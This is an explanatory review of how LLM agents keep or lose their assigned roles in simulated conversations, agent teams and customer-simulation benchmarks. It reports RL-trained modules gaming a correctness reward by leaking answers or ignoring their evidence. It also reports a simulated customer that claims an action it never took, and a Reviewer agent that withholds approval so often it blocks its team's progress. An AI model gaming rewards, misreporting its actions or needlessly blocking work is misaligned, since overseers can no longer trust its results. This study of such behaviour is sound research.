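In the shared transcript, the model playing the customer gets the front desk's lines under the label that normally marks its own output, so it may well continue in the front desk's voice. Relabelling the history for each model keeps the words and their order the same but marks which lines are that model's own.

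Two people then read the conversations and marked any in which a speaker took on the other's role. These are the rates with the shared transcript, from 50 conversations per pairing:

| Client | Responder: GPT-4o-mini | Responder: DeepSeek-V3.2 | Responder: Qwen-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82% | 63% | 57% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12% | 41% | 24% |
| Qwen-Plus | 9% | 33% | 19% |

In a typical case, a model playing a client asked for help with her finances, but soon asked the responder, "Have you thought about creating a budget first?" Ten turns later, it was offering emotional support.

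With the relabelled history, the human readers found no echoing in any of the nine pairings. An LLM judge still flagged between 3% and 24% of those conversations, which is a further reason to doubt low rates that rest on a judge alone. The human result is slightly uncertain because Luo and Laban write in one place that people read every relabelled conversation and in another that they read only those the judge had flagged. If the second is right, the readers could have missed some cases.

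The method did less for other kinds of role drift. Before and during each conversation, the team asked the client about its values, motivation and way of coping with stress, and measured how much the meaning of its answers changed on a scale from 0 to 2. Relabelling reduced the change by 0.006 to 0.042. It had the largest effect on GPT-4o-mini's answers about stress and no reliable effect on DeepSeek's answers about motivation. A model can evidently stay in the client role while the client's character changes.

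The Salesforce agents probably echoed even though their transcripts were correctly labelled. To insert an identity reminder, their published code finds the latest message with the assistant label and adds the agent's own role description to it, which makes sense only if each agent's own lines already had that label. The conversations in *SPASM* were easier in one respect, because the two speakers had nothing to negotiate. A builder should get the labels right first, since that takes almost no work, and then still test for echoing.

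### Conversations that settle into a pattern

Two models can also leave their roles together. When researchers let two copies of a model talk freely to each other, the conversation often ends up in the same place wherever it started. Researchers usually call this end point an attractor state, a term from the mathematics of systems that settle down over time.

*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* recounts the best-known case, in which Anthropic found in 2025 that more than 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and finally to near-wordless symbols. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor. Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* explains it as a feedback loop, in which a bias too slight to notice in one reply grows as each copy builds on the other's output.

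Other models settle into different patterns. *models have some pretty funny attractor states* describes a set of 30-turn conversations in which two copies of GPT-5.2 designed a "Growth Contract", then each asked the other for the personal details needed to complete it. Neither had those details. Both were playing the assistant, so the conversation had no user. The author says in the comments that they ran few conversations, so these are anecdotes and not rates. Attractors also change between versions of a model. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a summary of tests with 200 conversations per model, reports that the most common topic was consciousness for Claude Opus 4 and performativity for Claude Opus 4.6.

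Models seem less likely to enter the bliss state when they have a task than when they converse freely. A reader's comment on Astral Codex Ten quotes a passage, apparently from Anthropic's report on the model, that reports the state in about 13% of interactions within 50 turns when the models had specific tasks or roles. The figure is second-hand, but if it is right, a task or role made the state much rarer without preventing it.

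*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* tested roles directly. Pairs of models debated 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, one as supporter and one as opponent. The researchers turned each message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and first recorded where each model ended up when it debated a copy of itself. Each model had its own end region. They then paired different models and measured how far each one moved towards its partner's region:

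$$\alpha_{A|B} = \frac{(m_{A|B} - s_A)\cdot(s_B - s_A)}{\lVert s_B - s_A \rVert^2}$$

Here *s* is where a model ends when it debates itself, and *m* is where model A ends when it debates model B. If *s* were 0 for A and 10 for B, and *m* were 3, then *α* would be 0.3, because A moved 30% of the way to B's end point. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved least, with an average *α* of 0.27, and GPT-4.1 nano moved most, with 0.67. Haiku also tended to comment on the conversation itself, and its partners began to do the same.

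Some of this movement is regression to the mean. If a model's debate with itself happens to end somewhere unusual, its next debate will probably end nearer to its average, and part of that shift will count as movement towards the partner even if the partner had no influence. A simpler measure mostly avoids this problem. The final messages of two different models were on average 23.6% closer together than the end points of their separate self-debates. This figure depended heavily on the pairing, ranging from 68% for GPT-4o mini with GPT-4.1 nano to slightly below zero for Grok 4.1 with Gemini Flash.

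The debaters' assigned positions also shifted. On a questionnaire about the topic after each turn, the Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to move towards neutral answers on both sides of the debate, and some GPT opponents became more supportive of the proposal they were meant to oppose. Grok 4.1 held a strong position throughout. These shifts are weaker evidence of a lost role than a customer who welcomes guests to the hotel, because a debater can keep arguing a case after conceding it on a questionnaire. But they suggest that a simulated customer could soften with one front-desk model and stay firm with another, which would make a comparison of the two front-desk models unfair.

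A conversation can also have side effects unrelated to the role. Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, had six models talk to copies of themselves for 60 messages and then gave them surveys and harmful requests. Several reached the bliss state. The conversations shifted the models' stated beliefs about the world and raised the share of safe responses. The increase was largest after the bliss state, so a change that looks like a malfunction can still improve a safety score.

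Two models can also abandon a correct answer as they talk. Staron (2026), in *What are you talking about*, describes 12 pairings in which a "designer" and a "programmer" worked on a small mathematical game. Several pairs started with a correct program, moved on to related number theory and never returned to the program. In some mismatched pairs, the programmer copied the designer's text word for word. Staron calls this "semantic echoing", but a model can repeat its partner's words without taking over its partner's role.

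An agent's history may shape its behavior more than its role prompt does. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers swapped the memories and conversation histories of two agents on a shared messaging platform but left their personas in place. Over the next 24 hours, each behaved like the agent whose history it had received. One agent had gone silent before the swap, and the agent that received its history also did nothing. All 88 passages that the two wrote about their own actions were closer in wording to the other agent's than to their own.

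This was a single pair, and a model with pages of someone else's prose in its input will naturally pick up the wording. The silence is harder to explain that way. At the refund desk, the reviewer gets only the request, the policy and the order record, so it has no front-desk history to continue. A developer who later pasted in the whole conversation to give the reviewer more context would remove that protection.

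## Do models in a team keep to their own jobs, and does it help?

Echoing is fairly easy to spot, because an agent playing a hotel guest suddenly talks like the hotel's staff. It is harder to notice an agent crossing into a colleague's job, because the whole team works on the same task. If the refund desk's reviewer rewrites a weak request and then approves it, each message still reads like competent work. People who label failures in the logs of such teams seldom record an agent disobeying its role, but experiments that track which agent did what can find a lot of crossing.

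### How often annotators find it

A widely used count of failures comes from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), which sets out a list of failure types called MAST. Cemri, Pan and colleagues collected traces, the complete logs of what the agents wrote and did, from seven multi-agent frameworks, including ChatDev. Human experts analysed 150 traces, named the failures they saw and refined the definitions until the experts agreed well (0.88, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). An LLM judge then used those definitions to label more than 1,600 traces.

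| Group | Failure modes | Share of labelled failures |
|---|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task specification; disobeying the role specification; repeating steps; losing the conversation history; not knowing when to stop | 44.2% |
| Misalignment between agents | Restarting the conversation; failing to ask for clarification; drifting off the task; withholding information; ignoring another agent's input; acting against one's own reasoning | 32.3% |
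| Verification | Stopping too early; checking too little or not at all; checking incorrectly | 23.5% |

Disobeying the role specification means ignoring the duties or limits of a role, for example by behaving like another agent. It makes up 1.5% of the labelled failures, compared with 11.8% for disobeying the task specification.

The 1.5% is a share of failures, not of runs. If 100 runs had 500 failure labels, 1.5% would be seven or eight labels, so role disobedience could affect 7% or 8% of the runs. The figure also averages over very different systems. In ChatDev, Cemri and colleagues counted 45 cases per 100 traces with one underlying model and 4 per 100 with another, so the average is a poor guide to any particular team. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) also gives 1.5%, but its shares are identical to MAST's, so it isn't an independent count.

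MAST also describes only one kind of team. Its traces came from systems whose agents share a workspace and a coordinating program, as *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out. Some of the 14 failure modes, such as losing the conversation history, don't arise when each agent keeps its own context, as agents from different companies would.

### Crossing that leaves the score intact

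An agent that does another agent's job may improve the result, leaving no failure to label. Cao, Srinivasan and Bakker (2026) show this in *Do Modules Stay in Their Lane?* with two small systems that they trained by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was right.

In one system, a Decomposer splits a hard question into simpler ones, and a much smaller model, the Solver, answers them. The Decomposer is not allowed to solve anything itself. Yet the share of its sub-questions that contained the final answer rose from 14% before training to 60% after, so the Solver often had only to copy it. Accuracy rose throughout training, but 86% of the gain disappeared when Cao and colleagues added a penalty for departing from the role.

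In the other system, a Reader has to answer from a passage that a search program retrieves. To test whether it did, the researchers swapped the passage for one that implied the opposite answer. For example, one question asked whether Mount Diablo and Mount Tamalpais are in the same state, and the new passage placed Mount Diablo in Nevada instead of California. The Reader followed the new passage in 86% of cases before training and 54% afterwards. Ignoring the passage would give about 51%. Accuracy on the original questions again went up after training.

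Cao and colleagues also call this role drift, although it develops during training rather than within a conversation. It matters because the score holds only while conditions stay the same. A refund reviewer that relied on its general idea of what shops refund would look accurate until the shop changed its policy. These were small models under direct pressure from training, so the rates are weak evidence about off-the-shelf models. But a developer who tries twenty prompts and keeps the one with the best final score applies a milder version of the same pressure.

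### Teams that discuss a shared question

Many team failures have no obvious connection to roles. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examines agents that answer a question together over several rounds. The researchers ran 7,300 tasks in areas such as medicine, finance and coding, and analysed the 3,211 that ended with a wrong answer after more than one round. Language models summarised and tagged each failed discussion, and the researchers grouped the tags into six categories.

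Failures to recover from an error appeared in 94.9% of these discussions, and failures in reaching agreement in 83.4%. In a typical pattern, agents settled on a wrong answer soon after seeing each other's first replies, and later rounds reinforced it. The first figure is partly built into the selection, since a group that is still wrong after several rounds has, almost by definition, failed to recover. A comparison with 500 successful discussions is more informative:

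| Type of error | Successful discussions | Failed discussions |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Use of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Agreement | 51% | 93% |
| Recovery | 37% | 94% |

Groups that failed made reasoning errors no more often than groups that succeeded, but they corrected fewer of their mistakes. For this comparison, the labelling model was not told how each discussion ended, although it could probably infer the outcome in some cases. The labels seem sound. Three people annotated each of 200 failed discussions, and 98.1% of the errors they described before seeing the taxonomy fitted one of its broad categories.

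Pitre and colleagues then used the same questions to compare systems that differed in one respect. Giving agents a way to look up evidence cut the failure rate on two sets of questions from 74.6% to 36.4%. Assigning explicit roles had no detectable effect, though the result doesn't rule out a small one. All the agents in these groups worked on the same question, so a team with a division of labour is a better test of whether roles help.

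### Planner, Executor and Reviewer

Yang, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Division of Labor*, ran that test by removing the roles from a team and leaving nearly everything else in place. In the team, a Planner breaks a problem into steps, an Executor carries them out and a Reviewer criticises the answer, with the same model playing all three roles. The researchers tested gemma-4-31B and gpt-oss-120b each on 1,600 competition mathematics problems and 574 college science problems, and Llama 3.3 70B on 400 competition mathematics problems.

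A team gets at most six cycles, each a single pass through the three agents. If the Reviewer approves the answer at the end of a cycle, the program submits it to an evaluator, a separate instance of gpt-oss-120b that has the correct answer. The run ends if the answer is right. Otherwise, the evaluator returns a failing verdict and a hint, which it is instructed to write without revealing the solution. If the Reviewer withholds approval, the team starts another cycle without any outside feedback.

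Yang and colleagues compared three ways of organising the team:

| Version | What the agents receive |
|---|---|
| With roles | Separate role prompts. The Planner must not calculate or give a final answer. The Reviewer may approve only a complete answer, and must send the work back in a cycle that brought a failing verdict. |
| Role-free | The same short prompt for all three, which says that they are solving the problem together. Each gives its best answer so far and says whether it is ready to submit. |
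| Structurally enforced | The same roles, with fixed output formats. The Planner's format has no field for an answer, and the Reviewer's has fields only for a verdict, the part at fault and a criticism. |

Every version had the same number of agents, turn order, evaluator and limit on model calls. In the role-free team, the third agent's statement that it was ready replaced the Reviewer's approval. All agents could see the conversation so far except the enforced Executor, which saw only the problem and the plan.

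### Specialisation without better first answers

The researchers tested whether agents really divided the work by looking at each team's first cycle. They counted the cycle as collapsed if every one of the three agents gave its own final answer, since the team was then just three solvers in a row. The figures below are for mathematics. The role-free figures come from a version that never saw the evaluator's feedback, which makes no difference before the first verdict.

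| Model | Collapsed, with roles | Collapsed, role-free | First answer right, with roles | First answer right, role-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-4-31B | 0% | 97.6% | 80.2% | 80.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 12.0% | 84.6% | 71.3% | 76.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 87.2% | 30.8% | 31.6% |

The role prompts did make the agents specialise. The collapse rates exaggerate this somewhat, because the role-free prompt asks every agent for an answer and most of the change came from the Planner obeying a single prohibition. The Planner gave a final answer in at most 18.3% of first cycles with roles and at least 88.9% without them. The Executor answered either way, as its job required. The Reviewer's job was to criticise, but even with its role prompt it stated an answer in 49% to 82% of first cycles, perhaps because approving an answer tends to involve repeating it.

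Specialising did not produce better first answers. This makes sense when one model plays every part, because telling it to plan or to execute doesn't change its mathematical ability, much as giving it an expert persona adds little knowledge. The gpt-oss team without roles did about five points better, possibly because three separate attempts give more chances to be right, though Yang and colleagues didn't test that.

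A team may not be worth the extra model calls either. In an earlier set of runs, a single gemma-4 agent solved 86.9% of the same problems by the end, compared with 84.6% for the team with roles, and made about half as many calls. For gpt-oss, the team was 1.3 points ahead, a difference that could be due to chance.

### The Reviewer that withheld approval

The teams differed more after a wrong first answer. Yang and colleagues define recovery as the share of runs with a wrong first answer that end with a right one. When the role-free team could see the evaluator's feedback, it recovered more often than the team with roles in all five combinations of model and subject. For gemma-4 on mathematics, recovery was 60.9% without roles and 22.2% with them. Both teams' first answers were wrong on 236 problems. Of these, 89 were eventually solved only by the role-free team, and 4 only by the team with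 roles. Final accuracy was 92.1% without roles and 84.6% with them.

Yang and colleagues call this comparison exploratory because they added it after fixing their original plan and dataset, but they wrote down its design and main analysis before collecting the data. A second run with gemma-4 gave a similar recovery rate on mathematics (58.6%), but the difference on science was weaker and just short of statistical significance.

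Based on the logs, the team with roles may have recovered less because it submitted fewer answers. In gemma-4's failed mathematics runs, the team with roles submitted an average of 1.27 answers, compared with 3.20 for the role-free team. In 84 of 316 such runs it submitted nothing, so the evaluator graded its answer once at the end and the team never saw a verdict. Llama's Reviewer was even stricter, and its team submitted nothing in 205 of 276 such runs.

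The role prompt forbade approval in any cycle with a failing verdict, but that rule applied to only 19% of the gemma-4 Reviewer's refusals. In later cycles, when it was free to approve, it still refused 75% of the time. The third agent in the role-free team refused 4% of the time. Yang and colleagues suggest that a model told to criticise will look for flaws and find some. The Reviewer was arguably doing its job, but its refusals kept the team from learning that its answer was wrong.

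### Submitting every answer

To test this explanation, the researchers kept the role prompts unchanged but had the program submit the answer after every cycle, whatever the Reviewer decided. They did this test once, with gemma-4 on 400 mathematics problems. Submission counts are averages over the runs in which the first answer was wrong.

| Team | Submissions | Recovery | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
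| With roles, Reviewer decides | 1.13 | 19.8% | 81.8% |
| With roles, every answer submitted | 4.20 | 61.3% | 91.0% |
| Role-free, third agent decides | 3.34 | 54.9% | 90.8% |

When the team was forced to answer, recovery tripled with the role prompts unchanged. On the 70 problems that this team and the role-free team both first got wrong, each recovered 7 that the other didn't. These results are the most direct evidence that the option to withhold an answer held the team back and that the division of labour did little harm, but they are exploratory and come from one model and one subject.

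A further analysis compared the two teams as if they had received the same number of verdicts. For example, if the team with roles received two verdicts on a problem and the role-free team solved it only on its fourth, the problem counted as unsolved for the role-free team. On this comparison, the team with roles recovered 0.9 percentage points more often across all five combinations, with a margin from 1.4 points worse to 3.3 points better.

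Yang and colleagues devised this comparison after seeing the data, and it is less informative than its narrow margin makes it look. In 507 of the 998 pairs, the team with roles received only one verdict, a failure. The shortened role-free run had no chance to recover either, so these pairs tied automatically. Among the other 491, the margin runs from 2.9 points worse to 6.5 points better. The program also sometimes recorded a different answer from the one it graded, and correcting for this gives the team with roles a statistically significant lead of 2.9 points. So there is no evidence here that roles make a team worse at using a verdict, and they may help slightly.

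An experiment that removes a team's roles can easily mislead if it also removes the evaluator's feedback. In a system built from prompts, an agent often receives both through the same template, so deleting the whole template removes both. Without feedback, gemma-4's role-free team recovered in only 5.1% of failed runs and never changed its answer in 84.5% of them. A comparison with that team would make it seem that roles had quadrupled recovery.

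### The cost of strict enforcement

The enforced version stopped the Planner from giving answers because its format had no place for one. The Planner could still do the calculations in its plan, and an LLM judge found no real division of labour in 7% to 19% of the first cycles it sampled. Enforcement also made the Reviewer approve more often, although that wasn't its purpose. Recovery rose from 1.4% to 13.9% for Llama. It rose by seven to nine percentage points for the other two models, but those gains were not statistically significant.

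The formats caused a new kind of failure. If an agent's output broke the format, the program had the agent try again, and when the retries ran out the run ended with no result. This happened in 8.0% of runs for gemma-4, 9.9% for gpt-oss and 17.0% for Llama. Whether enforcement looks like a success depends on how one counts these runs:

| Model | Change in accuracy, unfinished runs counted as wrong | Change in accuracy, unfinished runs left out |
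|---|---|---|
| gemma-4-31B | −2.3 points | +1.9 points |
| gpt-oss-120b | −0.5 points | +3.6 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +1.8 points | +4.5 points |

Leaving out unfinished runs makes the method look better than it is, because the runs that finish are likely to be the easier ones. Yang and colleagues decided before collecting the data to count unfinished runs as wrong, and when they are counted that way, only gemma-4's loss in accuracy is statistically significant. In their main planned test, they compared enforcement's effect on accuracy across models and found no significant difference, though the Llama comparisons were too small to detect a plausible one.

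Some of these failures may be avoidable. When the researchers let the enforced Executor see the shared history again, gemma-4 gained 4.5 points, mostly because fewer runs stopped before finishing, but gpt-oss did not improve. An unfinished run is still a failure for a customer waiting for a refund, so if the refund desk requires strict formats, it needs a fallback, such as passing the case to a person.

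### Who gets to decide

A role assigns decisions as well as work. The Reviewer had the authority to decide whether an answer left the team, and this authority affected the results more than the division of labour did. A component can therefore keep its role perfectly and still harm the system because the role was badly designed. This Reviewer would score highly on role fidelity. A tester would have to follow what happens after a wrong first answer and count how often the team asks for a verdict to find the fault.

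Sometimes it helps to give agents less freedom to finish. Cemri and colleagues tightened the rules on which ChatDev agents could end the work, and the share of tasks completed successfully rose from 25.0% to 34.4% with one change and 40.6% with another. These percentages would fit 8, 11 and 13 successes out of 32, so the gains may be only three and five tasks. The results don't conflict with those of Yang and colleagues, because the Planner's team gets a hint and another try if it submits too early, whereas mistakes stay in the program if a ChatDev agent ends the work too early.

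Yang and colleagues accept that caution is useful when a wrong submission has serious consequences. They describe the strict Reviewer as a trade-off rather than a defect, and say that their experiment measured only one side of it. Their evaluator knew the answer and could be asked again without penalty, which favours the team that asks most often.

Their figures suggest that submitting every answer led to roughly six more wrong submissions for each additional problem solved. With the Reviewer in control, the team made about 0.9 wrong submissions per failed run (1.13 submissions minus 0.198 recoveries). With every answer submitted, it made about 3.6, which is 2.7 more, in exchange for 0.415 extra recoveries. That would be well worth it if the submissions were calls to an automatic test, but if each wrong one were a mistaken refund of $60, the shop would lose about $360 for every additional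 case it got right.

The refund desk's reviewer should therefore stay cautious, since its approval releases money and no evaluator will correct a mistake afterwards. But the shop could give the front-desk agent a program that checks the order number, purchase date and amount on a draft request. The agent could run it as many times as needed, and the program would have no power to approve a payment. The reviewer should also send back a reason with each refusal, in a separate field from its verdict. An agent that receives only the word "rejected" isn't told what to fix, and may well submit the same request again.

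## Can a model play the customer when another model is being tested?

Before the shop lets its front-desk agent talk to customers, it wants to test the agent on several hundred complaints, and to repeat the test after every change to the prompt. Hiring people for this is slow and expensive, so developers usually have a second model play the customer. The agent's score then depends on both models, although the shop only wants to measure the agent.

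### The simulated customer in τ-bench

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used test of this kind, set in an imaginary online shop and an airline. The agent gets a company policy and tools that read and change a database. GPT-4 plays the customer, following a written instruction that the agent never sees. In one task, the customer is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop can do only one of these, she wants whichever saves her more money, and she wants to hear both amounts. The instruction also describes her as in debt, sad and very brief.

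The customer model sees the conversation but not the agent's tool calls, and it ends the conversation by writing a stop marker. A program then compares the database with the one correct outcome, in which the agent has returned the bottle and changed nothing else. It also checks that the agent's messages contain the two amounts, 54.04 and 41.64. The agent scores 1 if everything matches and 0 otherwise.

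This scoring needs no LLM judge, but it depends on the model playing the customer keeping to its role. If the model playing Mei asks for the exchange despite her preference, the database ends up wrong and the agent scores 0. If it says at the start that returning the bottle saves more, the agent can score 1 without working that out. The program records both scores as the agent's.

Yao and colleagues revised each instruction until it seemed to allow only one outcome, and ran each retail task more than 40 times to find faulty ones. Even so, 4 of the 40 failures they later examined came from typos or ambiguities in the customer's instruction. The model playing the customer can also make mistakes when the instruction is clear. *AURA* (2025) reports that, in a manual check of 50 airline conversations, GPT-4o departed from its instruction as the customer in 11, by volunteering things, contradicting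 the instruction, leaving out details or misreading it. These mistakes didn't always make the agent fail.

Simulated customers seem to be more reliable when the situation limits their actions. *τ²-Bench* (2025) gives tools to both the agent and the customer, so a customer with a broken phone can change its settings while the agent gives advice. Human annotators found the simulated customer more reliable in this new telecom domain than in the older ones, because the tools and the state of the phone limit what the customer can plausibly do.

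### One agent and seven customers

*UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) measured how much the simulated customer matters by changing only the customer. GPT-5.5 was the agent throughout, and seven other models took turns as the customer in 375 tasks from the τ-bench family, covering telecom, airline, retail and banking.

They also scored the customer separately from the agent. For each task, Claude Opus 4.8 turned the customer's private instructions into a list of four to eight criteria, such as not giving a phone number until the agent asks for it. GPT-5.6 Sol checked the lists, and Opus 4.8 then graded each conversation without knowing which model had played the customer. The User Fidelity Score (UFS) is the share of conversations in which the customer met every criterion:

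$$\text{UFS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \left(c_{k1} \times c_{k2} \times \cdots \times c_{km}\right)$$

Here *n* is the number of conversations, *m* is the number of criteria for conversation *k*, and each *c* is 1 if the customer meets that criterion and 0 if not. Because the formula multiplies these values, a single failure gives the conversation a score of 0.

This makes the score strict. Tasks have 5.7 criteria on average, so a customer that meets each one independently 97% of the time passes about 84% of conversations (0.97 to the power 5.7), while one that meets each 91% of the time passes about 58%. The gap between the best and worst scores in the study could therefore come from a difference of about six percentage points on each criterion.

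| Model playing the customer | Agent's success rate | Customer's fidelity | Cost per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.6% | 86.4% | 5.6 cents |
| Gemma 31B | 73.7% | 84.5% | 1.8 cents |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.4% | 77.8% | 18.4 cents |
| Gemma 26B | 72.0% | 75.9% | 1.5 cents |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 72.0% | 75.2% | 0.6 cents |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 77.9% | 61.2% | 2.5 cents |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 64.4% | 59.9% | 1.4 cents |

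The same agent's success rate varied by 15.2 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Without GPT-5.4 mini, the range is 7.6 points. Each model played each task only once, so chance could account for a few of those points. But *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect over three runs of 115 retail tasks. Its agent, GPT-4o, succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. A builder who updates the simulated customer between two tests could easily mistake such a difference for an improvement in the agent.

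The agent's success rate is also a poor guide to whether the customer followed its instructions. The agent succeeded more often with Qwen3.6 as the customer than with Gemma 31B, although Qwen broke far more of its instructions. Across the study, the customer broke at least one instruction in 24.4% of the conversations in which the agent succeeded.

### Customers who say too much

The most common fault was giving information too early. Every customer had instructions to give a detail only when the agent asked for it. In one telecom conversation, where the agent should have had to find out who the customer was, Qwen opened with "I'm John Smith, by the way. My number is 555-123-2002."

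Jain and Sandhu counted 480 cases in which the customer gave information too early and 134 in which it strayed from its goal, for example by stopping early or accepting an outcome it should have refused. Straying from the goal lowered the agent's success rate by an average of 51.5 percentage points. Giving information too early lowered it by only 4.3 points, and in some combinations of model and subject the agent did better. A builder who looks only at the success rate will therefore notice when the customer strays from its goal but miss the more common fault of giving information too early.

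Early disclosure still changes what the test measures. In successful conversations, the agent made on average 1.06 fewer tool calls and asked 0.26 fewer questions when the customer revealed too much. An agent that never learned to ask for a receipt number could pass every test with customers like these. Jain and Sandhu did not test what happens if a developer also trains the agent on such conversations, but the effect could be worse, since training would reward the agent for succeeding without having to ask.

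Other faults can also leave the score unchanged. In another telecom conversation, Gemma 26B said it was turning off Airplane Mode and waiting, but it never called the tool to turn it off. The phone stayed in Airplane Mode, yet the agent passed the test.

The fidelity scores also have weaknesses. Opus 4.8 both wrote the criteria and applied them, so any misunderstanding of an instruction could affect both steps. One of the two researchers checked ten tasks and 50 further criteria or judgements, without a second reader. A check that didn't use the judge also suggests that the criteria miss some faults. In telecom, where the customer's correct tool calls are known, the customer missed one in 54 of 658 conversations. The judge passed the customer on every criterion in 23 of those 54.

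The ranking also depends on which criteria are included. Without those about early disclosure, Qwen rises from sixth place to third and Gemma 26B falls from fourth to last. The shop should therefore choose a model to play the customer based on which faults would spoil its own test. Early disclosure matters most if the shop is testing whether the front-desk agent asks the right questions, while invented actions matter more if it is testing whether the agent's instructions for resetting a device work.

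### The same tasks with people

A model can follow its instructions perfectly and still not behave the way a real customer would. To measure this, researchers have given τ-bench tasks to people, who read the instruction and play the customer in a chat window.

Seshadri and colleagues recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They first ran each retail task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, then chose three tasks at each of six levels of difficulty, from tasks the agent never completed to tasks it always completed. Each participant played the customer in four of these 18 tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent.

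With US participants, the agent succeeded in 45.2% of conversations, not far below the 50% expected with simulated customers, given the choice of tasks. The overall rates were close partly because errors in both directions offset each other. The agent succeeded with people 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had never succeeded with a simulated customer, but only 39.0% of the time on tasks where its simulated success rate was 60%. Across the difficulty levels, success rates with people and with simulated customers differed by an average of 15.1 percentage points.

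Some of the gap on the hardest tasks is an artefact of how the researchers sorted them. A model that succeeds at a task one time in five will fail it five times in a row about a third of the time (0.8 to the power 5 is 0.33), and the task would then count as having a 0% success rate. It would look easier with any new set of customers, human or simulated. The sorting explains less of the gap at the 60% level, though three tasks per level is a small sample.

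The agent did not serve all participants equally well:

| Participants | Agent's success rate | Average gap from simulation |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 points |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 points |
| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 points |

The difference between the two American dialects remained statistically significant after the researchers allowed for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The differences between countries were not significant. The simulated success rates were the same for all groups, so the gap was larger for speakers of African American Vernacular English because the agent served them worse. A test with one generic simulated customer would not have shown this.

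### Thirty-one simulators and 451 people

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people in the United States play the customer in 165 airline and retail tasks, with three conversations per task. They compared these people with 31 models playing the customer in the same tasks. GPT-5.2 was the agent.

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better with most general-purpose models playing the customer, and reached 77.8% with the most favourable one. A shop that relied on that simulated customer would overestimate its agent's success rate by about 14 percentage points.

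Transcripts of the same task suggest why. A customer wants to return an air purifier, and the agent asks for a name, a ZIP code and an order number. The human participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273", and later "I am not sure" when asked to identify the order. GPT-4o, as the customer, gave the name and ZIP code in a full sentence, said it didn't remember the order number, and thanked the agent for its help. The simulated conversation took three turns, compared with eight for the human one.

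To compare many such habits, Zhou, Sun and colleagues calculated how often each appears in people's messages and in the model's, and then how close the two figures are:

$$\text{Dice}_m = \frac{2\min(M_m, H_m)}{M_m + H_m} \times 100$$

Here *M* is the model's figure for habit *m* and *H* is the human one. GPT-4o used a polite phrase in 49.0% of its turns and people did in 15.3%, which gives a score of 48. 1.0% of GPT-4o's turns had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% of people's, which gives a score of 7. The overall index averages four groups of habits with two other measures: how closely the agent's success rate matches the human one, and how closely the model's ratings of the agent match people's ratings.

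The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 out of 100, well below the 92.7 that separate groups of people scored when compared with each other. The measurement of habits is crude because a program finds most of them by matching words. The word "instead", for example, counts as a change of strategy even if the agent has made no mistake.

The people in both studies were also playing a part. A real customer seeking a refund knows what she bought and cares about the result, whereas a participant has to remember the details from a page of instructions. Zhou, Sun and colleagues kept only conversations that an LLM judge rated as good enough role-play, which probably made them tidier than conversations with real customers. So these studies show how models differ from people in the same test, but not exactly how an agent would do with real customers.

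Human participants also often disagreed with τ-bench about whether the agent had succeeded. They judged 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench scored 0 to be successful, and a third of those it scored 1 to be failures or only partly successful. A participant may not notice that the agent has returned the wrong item, and τ-bench may score a solution as a failure even though a customer would accept it. Replacing the simulated customer with a person therefore doesn't fix every problem with the score.

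Two simulators can also produce the same average success rate for different reasons. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) pairs each human conversation with a simulated one and checks whether the agent gets the same result in both and, when it fails in both, whether it fails in the same way. If the agent fails with people because it misreads vague requests and with the simulator because it miscalculates refunds, the shop can't tell what to fix from matching success rates.

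### Obeying the script and resembling a person

Jain and Sandhu point out that their score measures whether a simulated customer follows instructions, not whether it resembles a person. John Smith broke his instructions by giving his name and number unasked, but a real customer might well start that way. A simulated customer that waits for each question and answers in a complete, friendly sentence may follow the script perfectly but sound unlike most real customers.

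*Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) warns that a more natural conversation can be invalid if the simulated customer leaves out something the original customer wanted or supplies information the original never gave. For example, if the original customer wanted a refund and the simulated one doesn't ask for it, the test no longer covers refunds.

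People often fail to follow the script too. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers. When the customer was a person, the customer was to blame in 62% of the failures and the agent in about a quarter, compared with 40% and about half when the customer was simulated. Making a simulated customer more human may therefore make it misread or forget its instructions more often. Those mistakes help if the shop wants to predict how many complaints its agent will resolve, because real customers are confused too, but they make it harder to compare two versions of the agent, because some failures will have nothing to do with either version.

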